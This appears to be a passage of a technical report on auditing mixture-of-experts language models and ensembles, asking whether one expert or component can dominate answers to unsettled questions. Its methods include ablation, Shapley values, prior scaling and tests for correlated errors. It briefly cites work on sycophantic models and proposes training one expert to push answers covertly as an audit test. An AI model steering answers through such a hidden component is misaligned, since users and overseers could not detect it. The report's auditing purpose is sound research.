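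Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts and runs eight experts per layer.

Suppose k is 2 and the gate gives expert A a weight of 0.7 and expert B a weight of 0.3. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but let these contain two. If A outputs (2, 0) and B outputs (−1, 4), the layer's output is

0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (−1, 4) = (1.1, 1.2).

Now suppose this is the last layer and the first number is the log-odds of answering "yes", with nothing else contributing. The probability of "yes" is then 0.75. If B's output were ten times as large, the first number would be −1.6 and the probability would fall to 0.17, even though A still had 70% of the weight. In the linear pool, a component with a weight of 0.7 that was certain of "yes" would keep the probability at 0.7 or above. A gate weight guarantees nothing of the kind, because an expert's output can be any size. The last layer works more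 like a logarithmic pool, since weighted contributions add up on the log-odds scale. (Models usually rescale the vector before reading off probabilities, which moderates the effect of very large outputs.)

If a gate favours one expert early in training, that expert gets more training and improves, so the gate favours it even more. To prevent a few experts from processing all the tokens, developers usually add a load-balancing penalty for uneven use. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) lists a penalty strength of 0.01 for one open model, OLMoE, and 0.001 for another, Qwen1.5-MoE. Developers can instead let each expert choose a fixed number of tokens, which balances the workload directly (*Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, 2025).

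Load balancing limits an expert's average share of tokens but doesn't limit its share on a particular subject. With eight of 128 experts processing each token, perfect balance means each expert processes 6.25% of tokens. An expert could stay within that limit and still process every token about prehistoric rain.

Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the gate's output. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two in each mixture-of-experts layer, alongside 64 others, of which the gate selects six per token. The shared experts are meant to capture common knowledge so that the others can specialise.

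### Why an expert is not a believer

A mixture-of-experts network combines its experts' outputs inside its layers, using weights from a trained gate. *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (2025) contrasts this design with an ordinary ensemble, which averages the final outputs of complete models using uniform or preset weights. The experts in a network therefore have no separate answers like the probabilities of rain that the weather service's forecasters each had before anybody combined them.

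The weights also differ in meaning from those in a Bayesian mixture, which apply to every question. *Peirce in the Machine* (2024) describes the gate as dividing the possible inputs into overlapping regions, with each expert learning to handle its own. A weight of 0.7 on A therefore means that A has been useful for inputs like this one, not that A has a 70% chance of being right.

Later layers also depend on earlier ones. Changing one expert's output in layer 5 changes the vector that the gate in layer 6 receives, so it may affect which experts run in all the later layers. We can ask what the network would answer without a given expert, but there may be no fact about what that expert believes.

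In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) decoded expert outputs in DeepSeekMoE, which runs six gated experts per layer, as if they came from the last layer. The layer's vector with only the top-weighted expert had a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 with the vector from all six, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Using one expert instead of six raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 5%.

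The similarity between the two vectors is weaker evidence that one expert dominates each layer than it looks, because both vectors included the output of all earlier layers. They would also be similar if all six experts added very little. Engmann and colleagues' results for OLMoE support this explanation. They removed the seven highest-weighted of the eight active experts in one layer, for one token at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, the average loss rose by less than 0.083, which corresponds to a drop of less than 8% in the probability of the correct next token. In the last layer it rose by 0.431, a drop of 35%. So in most layers, the network loses little when even the top-weighted expert is removed.

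### Super Experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a few indispensable experts while tracing the source of "massive activations", numbers inside a network that can be up to 100,000 times larger than those around them. They recorded the largest number each expert produced on a sample of text. They call an expert a "super expert" if its maximum is in the model's top 0.5%, exceeds a tenth of the model's highest maximum, and occurs in a layer where massive activations form.

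Three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts meet this definition. Their maxima are 744, 540 and 430, and the next highest is 63.5. Su and colleagues also tried looser and stricter cut-offs on this model and two others, and each model's count stayed the same.

They then pruned the super experts, so the network skipped them whenever the gate selected them, and compared this with pruning the same number of random experts. The first three rows of the table show averages over nine general tests, and the last two show averages over five harder tests of science, mathematics and programming.

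| Model | Super experts | Original score | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

Without their super experts, the two reasoning models repeated themselves on nearly every mathematics problem until they reached the length limit. Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts. Large outputs alone don't make an expert indispensable. Some experts in the last layer also produce extreme values, but pruning three of them raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, while pruning the three super experts raised it to 59.86.

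The proposed cause involves the first token of the text, on which the gate gives the super experts exceptionally high scores. Their huge outputs stay in that token's vector through almost all later layers. Later tokens then direct much of their attention to the first one, called an attention sink. Earlier work suggests that the sink lets the attention mechanism do nothing when it has nothing useful to add. After Su and colleagues pruned the super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the first token's share of attention fell by about 90%. Networks without experts also break down when researchers remove a handful of comparable weights.

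The same three experts are super experts in the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and in three versions with further training. The super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral also stay the same after fine-tuning. The set doesn't change whether the input is English, Chinese, mathematics or code, or legal and medical texts that differ a lot from the training data.

These networks can't function without their super experts, but this doesn't show that super experts determine which answer a network gives. Removing them leaves a model that can only repeat itself, so it loses every answer equally. There is also reason to doubt that they determine the answer, because a token's vector in these models depends only on that token and earlier ones. The super experts' effect on the first token therefore can't depend on the question that follows.

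### Whether a few experts do most of the work

Super experts stand out on the first token, but a small group of experts might also take most of the gate's weight on other tokens, whatever the subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains and recorded how three models' gates divided their weight among experts at the last token of each question. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of domains, then kept those with the best combinations of high and steady rank.

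In the layers listed, these "standing committees" have two to five members and receive between 30% and 70% of the gate's weight. The lists of top experts for different domains also overlapped heavily, with an average of 87% of the experts on either of two lists appearing on both. But multiple-choice questions tend to end in the same few words, so the exam format may explain part of this overlap.

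Wang and colleagues then blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In three representative layers, correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%. Wrong answers stayed at 52% to 59%, close to the original 58%, while missing answers rose from 3% to more than a third. Missing answers, rather than wrong ones, mostly replaced the correct ones, which again suggests a breakdown more than a change of belief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not block random experts as a control. The committee they list for an early layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B includes none of that model's super experts, so the two groups seem to be distinct.

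In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) conclude that such experts exist. They looked for experts that run often on mathematics questions, especially on the tokens that matter most for the answer. In each of ten models, they tripled the gate's weight on the one expert that scored highest on these criteria. Accuracy on a sample of mathematics questions rose in all ten, by 3% to 45%. They compared these results only with the unmodified models, so the experiment doesn't show how much boosting a randomly chosen expert would have helped.

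The two findings are compatible if a few generalists take most of the weight and many specialists share the rest. Wang and colleagues propose something similar. In their case study, words such as "which" and "suppose" went to committee members across domains, while technical terms were spread over many other experts. For an unsettled question on a narrow subject, the specialists may matter more than the committee.

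An auditor couldn't identify an influential expert from routing statistics. Engmann and colleagues tested four common measures, including how often an expert runs and its average weight when it does. At each of 200 tokens per layer, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a measure, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the damage. Across three models and 60 combinations of measure and layer, no measure reliably predicted which removal would do more damage. The gate's weight for that token did somewhat better, but only in OLMoE's last layer.

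In *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025) suggest that frequency of use is a poor guide partly because load balancing pushes the gate to spread tokens evenly, which can hide the experts that are best at a task. Wang and colleagues criticise the load-balancing penalty for working against a concentration they think arises naturally.

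Shared experts have a special position because the gate can't exclude them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tested whether models still ranked the right answer to factual prompts among their ten most probable tokens when only some experts could run. Qwen1.5-MoE, which has a shared expert, scored 0.85 normally, 0.03 with only the shared expert, 0 with only the top gated expert, and 0.82 with both. Correct answers therefore seem to depend on the shared expert, but it can't supply them without a gated expert.

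OLMoE, which has no shared expert, scored 0.15 to 0.19 with one active expert and 0.81 with three. Mixtral also has no shared expert, but it scored 0.86 with one active expert and 0.90 with its usual two. A model can therefore rely on a single gated expert per layer even if it has no shared expert. Mixtral's experts are few and large, which may explain the difference.

The benefits of shared experts in training also vary. In a small experiment in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025), networks imitated a layer of a language model best when half their active capacity was shared. *Chain-of-Experts* (2025) found that a shared expert improved results on one test of everyday reasoning but made little difference on two others.

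### Switching experts on and off

If a model's belief depended on a particular expert, switching that expert off should change the model's answer. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, came closest to testing this for facts. They asked two models the same factual questions in 12 to 42 languages and kept the questions that each model answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. For each question, they looked for experts with consistently higher gate weights in the languages where the model was right. They excluded experts that were important for many questions, since these might have been handling grammar or the style of question.

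Bandarkar and colleagues found an average of 20 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, out of roughly 6,000 in each model. They then switched off all the experts they had found for a question and asked that question again.

| Experts switched off | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
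| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The effect is specific to the fact in question, unlike the general breakdown that follows the loss of super experts. But producing it took about 20 experts, not one, and more than half of the correct answers survived. In GLM-4.5-Air, only 69 of 381 questions lost their correct answer in every language. Facts that a model knew in more than 80% of languages were much harder to remove. Some wrong answers became right, which suggests the network can reach the same fact by other routes.

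Bandarkar and colleagues also briefly tried the reverse, raising the same experts' gate scores in all languages, but this didn't supply the missing facts. They conclude that the experts are necessary but not sufficient, probably because the experts depend on information from earlier parts of the network. In this report's terms, the experts can block a correct answer but can't make the model give a chosen one.

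Changing the gate has larger effects. Bai and colleagues retrained only the gates, on tasks where the answer appears in an accompanying text. They then tested the models on NQ-Swap, whose texts contain altered facts, so a model has to follow the text rather than its memory. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 28.1% to 76.4% in OLMoE and from 27.4% to 82.2% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Blocking the experts that OLMoE's new gates favoured reduced its score by 73.2%, more than blocking the same number of the experts it had originally used.

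Some of the gain probably comes from learning the expected answer format, since OLMoE's score on an ordinary reading test also rose from 26.6% to 80.5%. Even so, the same experts can apparently support either the remembered answer or the one in the text, depending on how the gates combine them. A gate contains no answer of its own, just as the authority that declares a market's outcome holds no shares. Because the experts themselves are unchanged, an audit of the experts alone would miss the difference.

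There is less evidence about stances. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), a paper on models that tell users what they want to hear, cites earlier work with differing implications. One group steered models by switching on or off the experts most associated with a behaviour. Another found that routing depends more on topic than on behaviour, which would mean that the important difference lies in what the experts compute. If so, a model might send a question about ancient rain to the same experts whether it is about to answer "yes" or "no".

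### Inputs unlike the training data

The gate has no way to signal that an input is unfamiliar. It always selects k experts, and in the standard procedure their weights sum to one even if none of them suits the input. Unlike the sleeping experts in online learning, which determine when they abstain, these experts are active only when the gate selects them.

Even on familiar material, the gate learns little during training about the experts it doesn't select because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, the training loss measures only the route taken. Load balancing may lead the gate to send tokens to other experts, but it responds to average use, not to whether another expert would have been better for a particular token.

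To see how much this harms predictions, Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and compared the gate's choice in Qwen3-30B-A3B's last layer with 32 alternative sets of eight experts. On 79% of tokens, almost every set gave the right token a high probability, so the choice hardly mattered. On the hardest 7%, the gate's choice was the best of the 33 sets only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 3% for a random pick. It gave the right token an average probability of 40%, against 61% for the best set. No gate could achieve all of that improvement, because they picked the best set after seeing the right token. But retraining only the last gate, which has less than 0.001% of the parameters, changed how often two models solved competition problems.

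Tests on unfamiliar inputs give conflicting results about whether one expert becomes more dominant. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) found that harder or more ambiguous inputs flattened the gate's weights in a mixture of small add-on experts. Accuracy with a fixed four experts fell to 50.3%, while a method that ran more experts when the gate's output was uncertain kept 53.1% with the same average compute. But *Composing Non-Conjugate Factor Graphs with Closed-Form Variational Inference* (2026) reports that the gate of a forecasting ensemble can put nearly all its weight on a single expert that isn't the best for the data. The second result is more worrying for an unsettled question, because there would be no forecasting error to reveal the bad choice.

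Several proposals try to make unfamiliar inputs less dangerous. *Routing by Analogy* (Lyu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) stores good expert choices for a set of reference cases and reuses them for similar inputs. If no reference case is similar, the method uses the original gate, so it helps least with the least familiar inputs. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) instead improves the experts that the gate might choose by mistake. When the researchers forced each token to use middle-ranked experts, their model's loss worsened 4.3% less than the baseline's.

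Others use the gate's uncertainty as a warning. *Variational Routing* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that hidden uncertainty in the gate's scores reveals a change of subject better than the spread of its final weights. Such signals can still be weak. In *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, adding a measure of disagreement between experts raised a detection score from 0.640 to 0.668, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

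An unsettled question can look ordinary, however. "Did it rain here on this afternoon twelve thousand years ago?" consists of common words that the gate has processed many times, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably miss it. Training may even have shaped the answer, because the loss rewards predicting the next words in a document, whether or not they are true.

### An experiment on unsettled questions

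None of these studies shows one expert determining a model's belief on an unsettled question. Most measured accuracy on questions with known answers or how well a model predicted text. They also used open models, because the work requires access to a network's internals, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

A direct test could use 200 yes-or-no questions that nobody can settle and 200 with known answers, matched for subject, wording and the model's initial probability of "yes". Each question would have a second version with an added sentence that makes the model lean toward the opposite answer. The experimenter would then make two kinds of substitution at the last token before the answer.

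The first intervention replaces one expert's output on one token with the output it produces on the partner prompt, to measure how much that expert can shift the answer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 experts in each of 48 layers run on that token, or 384 in total, so testing each one on the 200 unsettled questions takes 76,800 runs.

The second substitution keeps that expert's output and replaces the outputs of all the others, to test whether the expert can sustain the belief regardless of what the others contribute. Suppose the model's belief starts at 0.9. If the first substitution lowers it to 0.2 and the second leaves it at 0.88, the expert dictates the answer, at least relative to the other experts, since attention also carries information between tokens. If the second instead lowers it to 0.3, the expert influences the answer but doesn't dictate it.

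The experimenter should choose candidates on half the questions and test them on the other half, because the most extreme of 384 experts will look influential partly by chance. As a control, the experimenter could substitute the outputs of random experts with similar gate weights. The experimenter would also need to check that each candidate's substitution leaves predictions of ordinary text intact, to rule out the kind of general breakdown that super experts cause. The most worrying result would be an expert that holds answers to unsettled questions but barely affects answers to settled ones.

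Existing evidence suggests that most experts would fail the second test. OLMoE lost little when seven of eight active experts were missing from an early or middle layer, and switching off about 20 experts removed fewer than half of GLM-4.5-Air's correct answers. The last layer is the most promising place to look for an expert that would pass, because no later layer can compensate for what an expert does there.

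A designer could also try to create such an expert on purpose by freezing the rest of the network and training one expert to push the answers to unsettled questions towards "yes", with a penalty for any change in the network's output on ordinary text. Success would show what a single expert can control, as Vice does for a single trader, even if ordinary training never produces such an expert.

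## How to detect a component's influence on unsettled questions

A dominant component can answer every checkable question well, so an auditor can't detect its dominance from its track record. The auditor instead needs to find the questions on which models disagree despite fitting the evidence equally well, and measure how much each component changes the ensemble's answers to them.

### Finding questions that the evidence leaves open

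The simplest method is to train the same model several times and compare the results. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting parameters. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on these. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and on 51% of a set showing objects in unusual settings.

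D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5, so early case counts can't distinguish the two cases. But in the model, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 15% in the second.

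The same thing happens in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a language model with six different seeds. On recordings like the training data, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On another collection of recordings they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that had done best on the first set did worst.

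Research on predictive multiplicity looks at individual cases instead of average accuracy. It starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses a reference model in place of the best one. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports a model within 1% of the best that gave 17% of people a different prediction.

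*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) distinguishes two measures of how much a set of rival models disagrees with a baseline model. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set differs from the baseline by some chosen amount. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single model differs by that amount. If three rival models each disagree with the baseline on a different 5% of cases, ambiguity is 15% and discrepancy is 5%. An auditor looking for unsettled questions needs the cases counted in the ambiguity, since a privileged component might decide any of them.

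Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set of a neural network. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that retraining reveals only the models that the chosen training procedures can reach. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists ways to reach more, including resampling the training data, switching off random parts of the network and perturbing its parameters. An auditor may not need many models. On an employment data set, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that the measured ambiguity levelled off with a small set of models. In a separate comparison, a small set came close to the ambiguity of roughly two million models. Varying both the data and the training settings mattered more than the number of models.

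### Training models to disagree

Retrained models may all learn the same simple explanation even when another fits the data just as well. For example, if every training photo of a cow shows grass and every photo of a camel shows sand, a classifier could learn to recognise either the animal or the background, and it might learn the same one with every seed.

DivDis, a method that Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced, looks for both explanations. It trains a network with several output heads, each of which makes its own predictions, and minimises

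error on labelled data + λ1 × dependence between heads on unlabelled data + λ2 × a penalty for lopsided predictions.

The second term measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. Lee and colleagues don't reward heads just for giving opposite answers, because a head that always contradicted another would still be using the same feature. The third term stops a head from giving every unlabelled photo the same label. With two heads, one may learn to classify by animal and the other by background, in which case they will disagree about a cow in the desert.

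DivDis next ranks the unlabelled examples by the total difference between the heads' predictions. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. In tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis did better with four such labels than two other methods did with 128. Nobody can label the question about the ancient afternoon, but an auditor can still use the ranking to find which questions the evidence leaves open.

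The amount of disagreement an auditor finds depends on the search method. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) tested how much more a rival model could disagree with a classifier on altered images than on ordinary ones. For images with simulated frost, training the rival with a new objective produced a gap of 0.457, compared with 0.059 and about 0.15 for two earlier objectives. An auditor using either earlier objective would have greatly overestimated how well supported the classifier's answers were.

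A search for disagreeing models can also flag questions that few people would call open. A flexible enough network could fit every green shamrock seen so far and still predict that the next will be blue. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the disagreeing model is a reasonable alternative, which brings back the problem of choosing a prior. DivDis also needs unlabelled examples of the questions to be examined, so it can't reveal a kind of question the auditor hasn't thought of.

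### Finding unsettled questions for language models

Few auditors can afford to retrain a large language model, but smaller experiments suggest where retrained models would differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the predictions of models trained with different seeds converge faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. The predictions of larger models also converged again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Retrained models may therefore differ most on obscure subjects.

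Smaller models that do a specific job take less compute to retrain. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses several reward models, which score a language model's responses during its training. The reward models differ in their random seeds or in which part of the data they were trained on. A large standard deviation among their scores for one response suggests that the response is unlike anything in that data.

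An easier option is to ask one model the same question many times, but consistent answers don't show that the question is settled. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models programming tasks whose descriptions left out necessary details. On one benchmark, all ten of a model's programs did the same thing for 50% to 73% of these tasks. The model had used one interpretation every time, and its answers didn't indicate that there were others.

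Comparing different models works better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models disagreed with one another much more about how to classify a text when human coders also disagreed. Disagreement between good models is therefore useful evidence that a question is open, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is closed, since the models may share a bias.

### Measuring which component moves the answer

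Once the auditor has a list of unsettled questions, the next step is to change something about each component and see how far the ensemble's belief moves. For a linear pool, P = w·p1 + (1 − w)·q, where q is the weighted average of the other components' answers. If the auditor raises w slightly and shrinks the other weights in proportion, P changes at the rate

p1 − q.

The weather service's senior forecaster says 0.9 and her colleagues average 0.25, so the slope is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. Raising her weight from 0.80 to 0.81 would raise P by 0.0065. This test works less well for a majority vote, where a small change in weight usually does nothing and occasionally reverses the result.

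Removing the component and rescaling the other weights leaves q, so the component's effect on the belief is

P − q = w·(p1 − q).

For the senior forecaster this is 0.52. Both measures are zero if she agrees with her colleagues, even though she could still keep the ensemble's belief near her answer if they changed their minds. The auditor should therefore also replace a component's answer with a different one, which moves P by w times the change in the answer.

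Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, take account of the other components that happen to be present. Let v(S) be the belief the ensemble would hold if it contained only the components in the set S. Component i's Shapley value is

the sum of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)] over all sets S that don't include i,

where n is the number of components and s is the number in S. This is the component's average effect on the belief over every order in which the components could join. (The Banzhaf index also considers every group a voter could join, but weights them all equally.) The values add up to the difference between P and the belief of an ensemble with no components. The auditor has to choose that starting belief, and 0.5 is a natural choice for a yes-or-no question. The cost is a bigger difficulty, because 20 components form more than a million sets.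 For larger ensembles, the auditor has to average over a random sample of orders.

### Scaling the prior up and down

In a Bayesian ensemble, the auditor can also test whether a belief comes from the prior or from the evidence. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior to a power α and see how the posterior changes:

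new posterior is proportional to prior^α × likelihood.

Raising the prior to the power α strengthens it when α is above 1 and weakens it when α is below 1. Kallioinen and colleagues give an example in which the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the likelihood (the probability that each hypothesis gave to the evidence) is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean is 4.31 when α is 1, 3.79 when α is 2 and 4.63 when α is 0.5. The method estimates such changes by reweighting existing results, so the auditor usually doesn't have to fit the model again. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest using the slope with respect to log2(α) at α = 1 as a single measure of sensitivity.

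The next step is to scale the likelihood in the same way. If a belief responds to both changes, the prior and the data may conflict. If it responds only to the change in the prior, it has little support from the data.

The second pattern appears on an unsettled question. In the example mixture, component A has a prior weight of 0.9 and assigns ancient rain a probability of 0.99. The other components assign it 0.2 and fit the evidence as well as A does. The mixture therefore assigns ancient rain a probability of 0.911. With α = 2, A's odds rise from 9 to 81 and the mixture's probability rises to 0.980. With α = 0.5, the odds fall to 3 and the probability falls to 0.793. Scaling the likelihood has no effect because the likelihood is the same for A and the rest.

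The test can miss a prior's influence. Kallioinen and colleagues note that scaling does not change a uniform prior. If A and the rest each started with a weight of 0.5, the belief about ancient rain would be 0.595 for every α, even though it would still depend entirely on the prior.

Scaling several priors together can also hide their influence. The statistician who trusted her thermometer estimated the tank's temperature at 19.5 degrees by combining a prior for the temperature with a prior for the thermometer's error. Setting α = 2 for both priors makes her more certain but leaves her estimate at 19.5, because the balance between them doesn't change. Setting α = 2 for the temperature prior alone lowers the estimate to 19.1, and for the error prior alone raises it to 19.7. Kallioinen and colleagues generally scale all priors at once, so an auditor should also scale them separately.

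### A different leader on each kind of question

Suppose an ensemble is a linear pool of three components, A, B and C, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their answers give the ensemble a belief of 0.64 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.45 that it rained on the ancient afternoon. The Shapley values use a starting belief of 0.5.

| Question and measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow: answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
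| Tomorrow: slope | +0.520 | −0.486 | −0.175 |
| Tomorrow: effect by removal | +0.260 | −0.146 | −0.035 |
| Tomorrow: Shapley value | +0.330 | −0.173 | −0.017 |
| Ancient afternoon: answer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Ancient afternoon: slope | −0.100 | −0.357 | +0.625 |
| Ancient afternoon: effect by removal | −0.050 | −0.107 | +0.125 |
| Ancient afternoon: Shapley value | −0.095 | −0.223 | +0.268 |

A has the most influence on tomorrow's forecast by every measure and C has the least, but the order is reversed for the ancient afternoon. An auditor who tested influence only on questions with known answers would conclude that C hardly mattered.

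However, C doesn't dictate the belief about the ancient afternoon. Its weight is only 0.2, so A and B can still move the belief almost anywhere. C has the most influence here because its answer is far from the others, but A still has the most power to constrain the belief. An auditor would see this by changing A's answer from 0.4 to 0.9, which would raise the belief by 0.25, to 0.70.

### Copies, breakdowns and averages

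Near-copies of a component can hide one another's influence. Suppose A's weight of 0.9 is split equally between two copies. Both give ancient rain a probability of 0.99, the rest give it 0.2, and the ensemble's belief is 0.911 as before. Removing one copy lowers the belief only to 0.846, because the other copy then has a larger share of the weight. Removing both lowers it to 0.2. Shapley values show this influence better, giving each copy 0.29, but with ten copies each value would be small and the auditor would have to know which ones to add together.

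Copies aren't always easy to recognise. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found two models from different companies, Google and Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An auditor can look for such groups by clustering models by their errors, and remove a whole group at a time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) clustered 17 models that answer questions about images this way, and the clusters largely matched the model families. The 17 models carried about as much information as three independent voters.

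Removing a component can also damage a network so badly that the result provides no evidence about belief. For example, pruning three super experts left one model repeating itself. The substitutions proposed for testing mixture-of-experts networks are usually safer than removal.

Averaging can also hide a component's influence. If an auditor tests the three-component ensemble on 999 questions like tomorrow's rain and one like the ancient afternoon, the average size of the effect of removing C is 0.035, compared with 0.26 for A. C's effect of 0.125 on the one unsettled question barely changes its average. The auditor should report influence on unsettled questions separately, along with the largest effects after checking them on new questions.

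### Agreement that comes from shared mistakes

None of these tests will find a bias that every component shares. If all of them assign ancient rain a probability of 0.9, removing any one won't change the ensemble's answer, and the question won't appear on a list of disagreements. Nobody can directly measure how common shared biases are on unsettled questions, but there is plenty of evidence from questions with known answers.

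Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models on a multiple-choice exam. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

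Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied rough numerical estimates from 15 fairly small models. They split each error into a part that all of a model's answers to the question shared and a part specific to one answer. The shared part made up a median of 90.6% of the variance. If ρ is this fraction, N answers are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

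independent ones, so 30 answers are worth about 1.1. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the spread among a team's answers but left the shared part unchanged. A narrow spread therefore told an observer almost nothing about how far the team was from the truth. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

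Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. If all three err independently, they are all wrong on 1/8 of questions. But if the number of wrong models is always odd, with the four possible combinations equally likely, the pairwise correlations are still zero and all three are wrong on 1/4 of questions. If the number is always even, with the four combinations again equally likely, they are never all wrong together.

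*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and measures joint failure in 67 models. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. On 79 science questions, the models were almost never all wrong when they chose from a list of answers, but they all failed on 10 when they had to write their own. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models fail together on open-ended questions.

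Some measures exaggerate similarity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. But each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, which by itself raises the correlation. A model that always forecast 0.3 and one that always forecast 0.6 would have perfectly correlated errors. Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem, but it doesn't work on yes-or-no questions, where two wrong models always give the same answer.

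Open-ended answers need similar care. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that language models give very similar responses to creative prompts. The original study counted two responses as convergent if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas also passed this threshold because they answered the same prompt. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt did not explain all of the similarity. They note that nobody had collected human responses for comparison.

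### What an auditor can do

An auditor with full access to an ensemble can start by recording each component's answers before the components see one another's. The auditor can group components by clustering their errors on settled questions. The next step is to train alternative models, including some trained to disagree, and list the questions on which models that match the ensemble's record elsewhere give different answers. For each of these questions, the auditor removes each component and group in turn, and also tries replacing its answer with the opposite one. To test for dictation, the auditor keeps one component's answer fixed and changes all the others. The gate, the prior and whoever declares outcomes need their own tests, since they can determine a belief without supplying an answer.

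An auditor who sees only outputs can still learn a lot if these include each component's answers. In the three-component example, the weights a, b and c must satisfy

0.9a + 0.3b + 0.5c = 0.64,
0.4a + 0.2b + 0.95c = 0.45,
a + b + c = 1.

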